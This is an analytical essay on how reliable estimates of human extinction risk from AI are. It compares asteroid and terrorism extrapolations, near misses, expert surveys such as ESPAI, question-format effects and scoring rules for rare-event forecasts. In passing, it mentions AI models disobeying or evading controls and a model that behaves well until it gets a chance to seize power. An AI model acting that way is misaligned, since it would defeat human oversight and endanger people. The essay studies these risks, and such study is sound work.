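Another approach is to extrapolate from smaller events of the same kind. Scientists have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and the number falls steadily as the size increases. Extending this trend gives a rate for impacts larger than any that people have seen. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites estimates that an asteroid at least 1 km across hits Earth once every 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km across once every 6 million years. At that rate, the chance of an impact of the larger kind in the next century is about 1 in 60,000.

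There is good reason to trust the curve, because large and small asteroids follow the same laws of motion and astronomers can look for the large ones directly. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains that scientists also use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. But the curve gives only the chance of an impact. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, it can't show whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid.

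Deaths from terrorism also follow a fairly regular curve, but nobody has a comparable theory of why. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) used a worldwide database to estimate the chance of at least one attack as deadly as 9/11 since 1968. The 9/11 attack killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest. Their estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, a threefold difference, even though the event had already happened.

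titotal extended the curve to an attack that kills everyone and got a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years, then advised readers not to take it very seriously. The data cover attacks with up to a few thousand deaths, and the human population is nearly three million times larger than that. If attacks ten times as deadly are ten times rarer, an attack on everyone would be about 2.8 million times rarer than one that kills 3,000. If they are a hundred times rarer, it would be almost 8 trillion times rarer. The slope of the real curve varied considerably over the period, and a slight downward bend could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

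According to *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013), statisticians who discussed the terrorism paper questioned whether attacks are independent and come from one unchanging process. A successful attack might inspire others or lead to better security. An attack that killed everyone would presumably involve something like an engineered disease, and we can learn little about that from the bombings and shootings in the database.

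titotal thinks a similar curve for deaths caused by AI would be even less useful. There are too few deaths to fit one, and if there were enough, the curve would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But it would describe the systems that caused those deaths, whereas people worry about more capable ones. A 5 km asteroid does what a 1 km asteroid does with more energy. A chatbot that gives someone fatal advice and an AI that takes over a country may have very little in common.

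### Near misses

When a disaster has never happened but has come close, an analyst can estimate its chance by counting the near misses and multiplying by the chance that each would have turned into the disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this for reactors since 1979, using event trees to estimate how near each incident came to melting the core.

There have been several false alarms of nuclear attack. In November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a huge Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. A faulty computer chip caused more false alarms the following June. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a mistake, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. In 1995, Russian radar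 operators briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack.

If each of these four alarms had a 1% chance of starting a war, the chance that at least one would do so was about 4%. If each had a 10% chance, it was 34%. Historians can count the known alarms, though secrecy probably hides others, but they have to judge how likely each was to start a war. For example, Petrov's superiors might have dismissed the warning even if he hadn't. President Kennedy was well informed when he put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, but he was also relying on judgement.

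People can also read a near miss as evidence of safety. Before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's rockets on several flights, and NASA managers took the safe return of those shuttles as proof of a safety margin. The engineers who objected were right, although, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes, they had no large statistical trials to draw on.

An analyst could also count the cases in which AI models have disobeyed or evaded controls. The count would rise if companies monitored their systems better, even if the systems behaved no worse. The analyst would then have to estimate the chance of each case leading to extinction. That estimate would be as much a guess as a p(doom), because AI has no failure records like those for reactor parts.

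### Humanity's record of survival

Modern humans have survived every eruption, asteroid impact and epidemic for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore treat 1 in 14,000 as an almost certain upper limit on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes. If they instead set the limit at the risk that would have given humans a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long, it falls to 1 in 87,000. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers it further, to 1 in 870,000.

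One objection is that any species that calculates its own extinction risk must have survived long enough to do so, however dangerous its past was. A person who has survived Russian roulette five times would be unwise to conclude that the gun is safe. The objection applies to every method here that relies on a clean record, since no human record could include a human extinction.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limit. Suppose a typical human species dies out within 1,000 years but usually needs a million years to develop science. The few species that develop science before dying out must have done so unusually quickly, so their scientists would find a history of about 1,000 years rather than our 200,000. A long history is therefore still evidence of low risk. In their simplest model, in which science arrives by chance, allowing for the objection raises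 the limit of 1 in 14,000 by only about a fifth.

The exception is a world in which science can't develop until nearly 200,000 years have passed. Everyone who asks the question would then have a long history, so we could learn almost nothing about the risk from its length. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such things were widespread in Europe. They also compared their limit with the fossil record. By the estimates they cite, mammal species die out at a rate of no more than about 1.8 per million years. Thomas (2024) goes further in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that the impossibility of observing our own extinction doesn't bias such estimates at all.

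This calculation doesn't put a low limit on the risk from AI, because it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude new technologies. They note that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, then by Kennedy's odds the risk in 1962 alone was more than four times their highest limit on annual natural risk. The same method, applied to the 80 years that computers have existed, would rule out with near certainty only an annual risk above about 16%.

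A 10% chance of extinction from AI within a decade is about 1% a year, nearly 150 times the highest natural risk compatible with humanity's history. Anyone who gives that figure is claiming that AI is far more dangerous than nature has been. That could be true, but the claim needs evidence about AI.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

All of these calculations assume that the analyst has made no serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters so much when the answer is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the analysis is sound. Then:

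P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the analysis is sound, which is all that a report can provide. Suppose a report puts it at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The reader's estimate should be:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

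This is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In 1954 American physicists predicted that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had not accounted for the energy from one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a crew member on a Japanese fishing boat.

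Particle accelerators provide an example closer to extinction. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They argued that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the physicists had overlooked the survivor problem, since nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the experts' original conclusion held up even though they had missed a flaw in their argument for it.

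*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist suggested in a talk that the chance of a later collider creating a disastrous black hole was below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that number as an overall estimate. Ord and colleagues were more impressed by the published safety case, which relied on several arguments. Physicists expected any black holes to evaporate. If that was wrong, other arguments from physics and from the long lives of dense stars still suggested that the Earth was safe. Independent arguments reduce the risk that a single mistake invalidates the conclusion.

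Allowing for mistakes in an analysis nearly always raises a tiny estimate. The true risk could also be lower than the report's figure, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise by far more than it can fall. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the extended terrorism curve is wrong at that scale, and the risk in that case is 1 in 10,000, the overall figure rises from 3 in a billion to about 1 in 100,000.

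The formula is therefore awkward for people who say the risk from AI is one in a million, because they would have to be extraordinarily sure of their reasoning. But it does not support an estimate of 10%. Suppose a model of AI catastrophe produces 10% and has an even chance of being unsound. The overall estimate then depends more on the guess about the risk if the model is unsound than on the model itself. If that risk is 0.01%, the overall estimate is about 5%. If it is 30%, the overall estimate is 20%.

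### The conditions AI would have to meet

Asteroid estimates are credible because the process is stable, smaller impacts provide many comparable trials, and physics links small impacts to large ones. The estimate of the contrast agent's risk is credible for the first two reasons, and doctors don't need to extrapolate from mild reactions because they look for the severe reaction itself. The risk of extinction from AI meets none of these conditions well.

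AI is changing quickly. Companies keep releasing more capable systems and changing the safeguards, so the risk next year could be higher or lower than this year. Even thousands of past years would therefore be a poor guide to future risk.

AI also has fewer comparable trials than its heavy use suggests. A billion conversations with one model may be closer to one trial of whether it would try to seize power than to a billion, because the conversations are not independent. Every copy of the model has the same flaws and may behave well until a particular opportunity arises.

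Of these conditions, researchers have the best chance of improving the link between small failures and large ones. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk estimate against the smaller, more common disasters it also predicts. Researchers could test a theory of how failures of control grow with AI capability in the same way, and forecasts of smaller AI harms might eventually supply some of the data. No such theory yet links small AI failures to large ones the way physics links small asteroid impacts to large ones.

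The absence of an AI catastrophe so far does little to settle how likely one is. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 10% per decade and another puts it at 0.01%. If that risk had been present for all 80 years since the first computers, humanity would have had a 43% chance of surviving them under the first estimate and a 99.9% chance under the second. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely should now be about 70% confident in the lower one. If the risk has been present only for the two years since 2024, that confidence should be 50.5%.

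## Whether survey answers measure what respondents believe

Past events can't show whether AI is as dangerous as some of its builders fear, so people often turn to what the builders think. A survey of AI researchers can at best measure their opinions, and it may fail to do so because those who reply may hold different opinions from those who don't. Someone who has never thought about extinction may also write 5% just to answer the question.

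The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a good case for testing these worries. It is the source of the often repeated claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction, and AI Impacts, which runs the survey, has published its questions, methods and data.

### How the 2023 survey worked

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They wrote to 20,066 of them, and about 18,500 of the addresses worked. A total of 2,778 people answered at least one question in October 2023, a response rate of 15%.

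The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. In a pilot, the organisers offered $50 to one group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another. The paid group replied more often, so the organisers offered everyone $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. They also sent at least four reminders.

Most of the survey was about when AI would be able to do particular tasks. Near the end, respondents saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the first question, the cause was future AI advances. In the second, it was human inability to control future advanced AI systems. The third was the same as the first but with a limit of 100 years.

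All respondents also answered a broader question. They had to assume that at some point there would be high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers). They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
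| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On the first question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, which would fit a range from 1% to 20%. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

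AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published a full report. In July 2025, Katja Grace said in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results should be out soon. Hanania cites a median of 10% from an unnamed December 2024 survey, which may be the AI Impacts one. That figure wouldn't necessarily mean that researchers had become more worried, because the question about inability to control AI already had a median of 10% in 2022 and 2023.

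### Who replied

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. In this survey, 85% of the researchers did not respond, so the bias could be large. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI Impacts announced the results, pointed out that many medical journals won't publish surveys with response rates below about 60%.

Grace and her co-authors reply that low response rates are normal for a survey this large. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys, which had a median response rate of 26%. The analysis predicted a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This shows that ESPAI's response rate was no worse than that of similar surveys, but those surveys may be biased too.

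The published figures allow a rough estimate of how strong response bias would have to be to change the results. On the question with five outcomes, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up only half of the field, and with any stronger bias the field's median would be below 5%. For the share of the field giving at least 10% to be half the reported 38%, researchers with that view would have to be about 2.6 times as likely to reply as the others.

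A ratio of 1.4 is plausible. The organisers looked up public information about samples of respondents and non-respondents, and estimated that industry researchers were 61% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and women 66% as likely. A ratio of 2.6 is much less plausible, because the invitation didn't mention risk. The finding that a sizeable minority of researchers see a serious risk is therefore fairly reliable, but the exact median is not.

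Grace gives several reasons to think the bias is small. According to AI Impacts, only about 15% of people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered something, 95% reached the end. Only 10% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, so campaigners can't have dominated the results. And respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought had the same median of 5% as everyone else.

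This last result is good evidence that worried researchers did not dominate the survey, but weaker evidence that sceptics didn't stay away. In 2024 the organisers asked non-respondents why they had declined, and two of the twelve who answered said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are far too few to show how common that motive is.

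The organisers could learn more by paying a random sample of researchers enough that most would reply, then comparing their answers with those of the other respondents. Grace agrees that this would help, but says that offering $100 in an earlier round did not raise the response rate.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she rarely does extra work for strangers who email her. She said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that people who get less email were probably more likely to reply, and that these would tend to be junior researchers. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to reply as the average.

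The effect on the answers seems to have been small. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 58% of all respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 59% of researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 56% of those with at least 10,000. But the share was lower among researchers who had spent longer in their field. It was 48% among those with 20 years or more, so the median for that group must have been below 5%.

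Mitchell also complained that the organisers had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. The organisers added four venues in 2023 and found that authors there answered much like authors at the original two. But none of the six venues specialises in ethics, so the survey can't show what researchers in that field think.

Some critics suspect that funders bias the surveys. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism. Grace answers that funding for this kind of survey is easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. In 2022 she also sent invitations under several affiliations, including Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment. Readers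 can judge the wording of the questions for themselves without settling the funders' motives.

### Loaded questions and missing mechanisms

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect doom, and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

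The assumption can't explain the 5%, however. It applies to the question with five outcomes but not to the three questions about extinction, whose medians were as high or higher. Grace also notes that half of the respondents had answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and he wants funders to pay for research on each risk instead. This doubt is harder to answer than his other complaint, because a sixteen-minute survey leaves little time for analysis and Grace herself treats the answers as rough estimates.

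Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. Van Erven objected that it asked about extinction without giving a mechanism or saying what the AI could do or when. One of the three questions did name a cause, the inability to control AI, but not how this would lead to extinction. Answers to that question were higher than answers to the question with no stated cause. They should have been no higher, because AI advances could also cause extinction in other ways, such as people deliberately using AI to kill everyone.

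The organisers gave each respondent only one of the questions, chosen at random. No respondent therefore contradicted themselves, but the groups should have held much the same beliefs. If the wording made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the two means (16.2% and 19.4%) would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had the same pattern.

In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, which was an error because their event couldn't happen unless the first group's event did too. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made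 the suspension easier to imagine.

Adding a mechanism to a one-line question, which van Erven's criticism might suggest doing, could raise respondents' probability estimates without making them more accurate. Carlsmith's six premises partly avoid this problem because each added premise lowers the overall probability.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts argues that the 5% figure is robust because four differently worded questions gave medians of 5% or 10%. The means seem less consistent, since those for the three extinction questions averaged about 17%, while the same people gave an extremely bad outcome an average of only 9%.

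The 9% should be the higher of the two figures. The question behind it assumes that machines better than people at everything will exist, which most people would consider more dangerous than a future where they might not exist. It also covers any extremely bad outcome, with extinction only as an example. Some respondents may have thought that disempowerment would be merely bad, or even good, but the format of the question probably mattered too. When people have to fill in five boxes, four of them are reminders of what else might happen, which a question about extinction alone doesn't provide.

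The medians don't show this difference because respondents tend to give round numbers. Few are likely to choose 6% or 7%, so a median can stay at 5% while many answers above it change.

The answers about timing depended even more on the wording. In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When respondents were asked about automating every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, and the authors say they don't know why the answers are almost 70 years apart.

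They also found that people who named the year in which a machine would have a 50% chance of doing every task expected it in 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for set years expected it in 34. AI researchers presumably have more settled opinions about AI progress than about human extinction. If a small change of format can double their estimates of when AI will reach a milestone, their estimates of extinction risk probably aren't much more stable.

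### Answers that took little thought

Grace's best defence against non-response bias also casts doubt on whether the answers reflect what respondents believe. The survey's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this". If people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else, 5% may just be what people write when an outcome seems unlikely but not absurd. One commenter on the forum suspected that many respondents used 5% to mean "small chance, don't know".

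Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal gave a higher median on the extinction questions, 9% compared with 5%. Thinking about AI may have made them more worried, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues mention both explanations but can't distinguish between them.

Their preprint also contains a more dramatic comparison, in which 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. But another of its tables gives the first group a median of 5% on that question. That median means at least half the group answered 5% or less, so the two figures can't both be right. The 71% should not be used as evidence that thinking more makes researchers pessimistic.

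The median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the 14 months between the last two surveys, the expected arrival of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Researchers may believe that the danger doesn't depend on when it arrives, or they may have given a stock answer both times. A 2019 survey asked 524 researchers from two of the same conferences about the same five outcomes and got a median of 2% for the worst one, which is evidence against the 5% being purely automatic.

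A stock answer such as 5% still indicates that a researcher is unwilling to dismiss extinction, but it gives little reason to think they would reject 1% or 0.5%.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested how much the question format affects answers when they surveyed college graduates from the general public. Some respondents gave the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage. Others first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million.

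At that ratio, someone who would have answered 5% in the first format would answer about 1 in 20 million in the second. That is about half the chance that a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave a randomly chosen American baby of growing up to be president (1 in 10 million). Since the two groups didn't differ in the arguments or evidence about AI they were given, most of these people can't have had a definite probability in mind before the researchers asked for one.

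The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer. One commenter attributed the result to the form, because people see percentages in election forecasts and odds in lotteries. Another attributed it to the examples, and suggested giving one group percentages with rare examples, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group "1 in X" with common ones, such as a coin toss. If the first group gave tiny probabilities and the second didn't, the examples would be the cause.

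An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the organisers. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's own participants, because most of the experts already had opinions on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A smaller effect seems likely, but even a much smaller one could matter. An answer of 5% would become 1 in 200,000 if the new format lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 10,000.

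Grace has several replies on behalf of her respondents:

- Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many people answered 10% or 50%. If 5% really meant a minute chance, it is unclear what those answers meant.
- People who have thought a lot about AI have had more time to compare it with other improbable events, yet their estimates are no lower.
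- She knew of only one experiment that had found the effect, and nobody has shown that the tiny answers are more reliable than the ordinary ones.

The first two replies are good arguments against the idea that researchers have a tiny number in mind and fail to write it down. They don't address the possibility that a researcher has no number in mind and makes one up to suit the form. In that case, the same person could sincerely answer either 5% or 0.0001%, and the 5% would not be a failed attempt to write the smaller number.

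The third reply is better, since a considered opinion should be harder to shift. But the people who kept thinking about AI may be the ones who already found it alarming, and they would also have seen other people's estimates given as percentages. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though they expect expertise and training in mathematics to reduce it. Giving half of the next survey's respondents the "1 in X" format would test this. The institute's employee said that there was very little research on how people judge low probabilities and that the institute had begun a project on the subject.

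### Older research on small risks

Earlier experiments make a large effect less surprising. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans to estimate how many people died each year from various causes. They told some respondents that about 50,000 died in motor accidents and others that about 1,000 died by electrocution. People told the electrocution figure generally gave lower estimates for the other causes. Both groups tended to overestimate rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimate common ones, such as strokes.

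Training may not remove the effect. In 1995 Slovic and John Monahan showed people descriptions of psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone. The answers depended heavily on whether the response scale offered mostly large probabilities or mostly small ones. Slovic and Monahan repeated the study with experienced forensic clinicians, who assess such patients for a living, and got similar results. They suggested that people do not have consistent values for these probabilities in mind.

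Within each format, though, participants tended to give higher probabilities to the patients they considered dangerous. People apparently rank risks more consistently than they place them on a scale. If AI researchers are similar, a survey should be better at showing which risks worry them most than at showing whether extinction has a 5% or a 0.05% chance. Comparisons between questions are also less affected by non-response bias, since the same people are missing from both.

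A survey can avoid small percentages by asking whether people agree with a statement. In 2022 another team asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. This shows that the concern extends well beyond a few famous researchers, though only 5% of the target group took part. The question also relies on a vague word, "plausibly", which respondents may interpret differently.

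### What counts as a catastrophe

Even respondents with firm opinions can only answer the question they are asked. Scientific American noted that headlines about ESPAI reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but the questions combined extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment. Grace says it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other dangers, and in her experience AI researchers more often worry about something short of extinction. The probability respondents assign to extinction alone could therefore be well below the 5% median.

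The MIT Delphi study used a far wider definition of catastrophe, which $100 billion in losses was enough to meet. A wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost that much would count, even if nobody died.

The definition makes an enormous difference when someone combines the risks. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks above 10%. If each of those 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be:

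1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The real figure could be much lower, because the risks overlap and one event might be counted several times. Still, an expert could expect a catastrophe of this kind within five years and think human extinction almost impossible without contradicting themselves. The study's results therefore don't conflict with the much lower figures from LEAP.

One of LEAP's questions asked panellists about the views of other experts, but the first reports presented the answers as probabilities of the events themselves. The two can differ widely. Suppose a question asks what share of experts will say in 2030 that AI progress has been rapid. A panellist who is certain that progress will be slow might still answer 20%, because they expect a fifth of the experts to call it rapid. Reporting that answer as a probability would wrongly imply that the panellist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress.

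Written explanations can help catch such mistakes, because a panellist who explains how colleagues will vote is clearly not estimating the chance of the event. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of participants' explanations. ESPAI asks only some respondents for written answers, so most of its extinction estimates come with no explanation of what the respondent was imagining.

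## Whether a track record can show whose estimate to trust

A survey answer comes with no evidence that the respondent is good at such questions. Weather forecasters and superforecasters have that evidence, because they have made hundreds or thousands of predictions and checked them later. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can show whose estimate of extinction to trust, because scoring can't show who is better at judging very small risks. If a record could show this, the forecaster wouldn't have to explain the reasoning behind the estimate. Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mathematical, so anyone can check that part.

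### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − x)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1, although some forecasters double it. The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

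log score = ln(p) if the event happens, or ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

The log score is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. If someone gives a 20% chance of rain and the day stays dry, their Brier score is 0.04 and their log score is −0.22. If it rains, their Brier score is 0.64 and their log score is −1.61.

Both rules are proper, meaning forecasters can expect the best score by stating the probability they believe. If the chance of rain is 20%, forecasting 20% gives an average Brier score of 0.16, while forecasting 10% gives a slightly worse 0.17.

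The rules differ most on rare events. Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 1% chance and forecaster B gives it one in a million:

| | A (1%) | B (1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if nothing happens | 0.0001 | almost 0 |
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Log score if nothing happens | −0.01 | almost 0 |
| Log score if the event happens | −4.6 | −13.8 |

If the event happens, B's Brier score is hardly worse than A's, and B can catch up after about 200 similar questions on which nothing happens. Under the log score, B needs more than 900 such questions. If B had said zero, B's log score would be minus infinity and B could never catch up. In their plan for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend the log score because it is more sensitive to differences between low probabilities.

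### How many forecasts it takes

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F knows every true probability and reports it. G also knows them but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect overestimation like G's.

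The number of forecasts depends on F's average lead per event and on how much luck changes the gap between their scores. If luck is the standard deviation of that gap for a single event, then:

forecasts needed ≈ (1.645 × luck / lead)²

The 1.645 comes from the normal curve, which has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average.

F's lead over G is tiny. When an event's true probability p is below 1%, G's Brier score is worse than F's by (0.01 − p)² on average. Only one event in a hundred is that unlikely, so F's average lead over all events is 0.01³/3, or about 0.00000033. With the log score, the average lead is about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025.

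How much luck affects the comparison depends on whether F and G forecast the same events, and the essay assumes that they don't. One of them may then get harder questions, or have worse luck with similar ones, and these differences are nearly a million times larger than F's lead on the Brier score. Under this assumption, the essay's figures are, if anything, too low, because they are rough estimates that leave out constants. The full calculation gives about 2 billion forecasts for the log score and 2 trillion for the Brier score.

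But tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers to 99% of the questions and score the same on them, so luck on those questions would not affect how the two compare.

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average lead per event | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Luck per event, different questions | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Luck per event, same questions | 0.005 | 0.00006 |
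| Forecasts needed, different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Forecasts needed, same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Forecasts needed, same questions, only events below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The number of questions needed therefore falls to roughly 100,000 under either rule. Most of those questions do not help to tell F and G apart, and an organiser who asked only about events with a true probability below 1% would need about 1,000. Around five of those events would happen, as F expects, while G expects ten. With so few events the normal curve is only a rough guide, but the number needed is clearly in the thousands, not the billions.

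G is also a rather mild case. The events that G overestimates have an average probability of 0.5%, so G expects only twice as many of them as will happen. People who disagree about AI often differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and it takes fewer questions to test an error of that size. Suppose a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be:

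0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

This is the rule of three applied to a forecaster instead of a surgeon. The log score leads to the same conclusion. After 300 such questions, B leads A by about 3 points, so the outcomes were e³, or about 20, times more likely under B's forecasts than under A's. The outcomes are hardly evidence for one in a million, though, since a forecaster who had said one in 10,000 would have scored almost as well. It would take about 30,000 questions without an event to count as strongly against that forecaster as the 300 do against A.

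The main difficulty is finding 300 suitable questions. They have to be independent, which rules out asking about 300 kinds of AI disaster that all depend on whether people can control AI. They also have to be similar enough to extinction from AI that success on them is evidence of skill at forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe that forecast, and 300 correct forecasts about rare floods or coups wouldn't make it much more credible.

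Existing records rarely test small probabilities, since the organisers of the best-known geopolitical tournaments chose questions whose answers seemed far from certain. Some tournaments may even reward G's habit. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a survey of the automated forecasters that won money in a Metaculus contest in autumn 2025. Among these winners, capping predictions at a minimum and a maximum was the practice most strongly associated with doing better. A cap limits the damage to a program's score when it is overconfident, but it also means that the program's record can't show whether it can tell a 0.01% risk from a 1% risk.

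Scoring could therefore sometimes detect overestimates of small risks, although Narayanan and Kapoor claim it never could. They are right that present records don't show who avoids such overestimates.

### Averaging a high estimate and a low one

The same formulas can test Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the log score's infinite penalty pushes unsure forecasters towards high estimates.

Take someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.001% or 10%. The average is about 5%, and these are the log scores that the person should expect for different answers:

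| Answer | Expected log score |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.346 |
| 5% | −0.199 |
| 10% | −0.215 |

The best answer is 5%. Exaggerating to 10% also worsens the expected score, but much less than answering 0.1%, the midpoint if the person compares the two risks by their ratio. An answer of 5% is also best under the Brier score, which has no infinite penalty, so the infinite penalty isn't the reason.

The 5% figure is correct for betting or for calculating expected deaths, and there is no bias to remove. But it is a misleading description of what the person thinks the risk is, because they are sure the risk isn't 5%.

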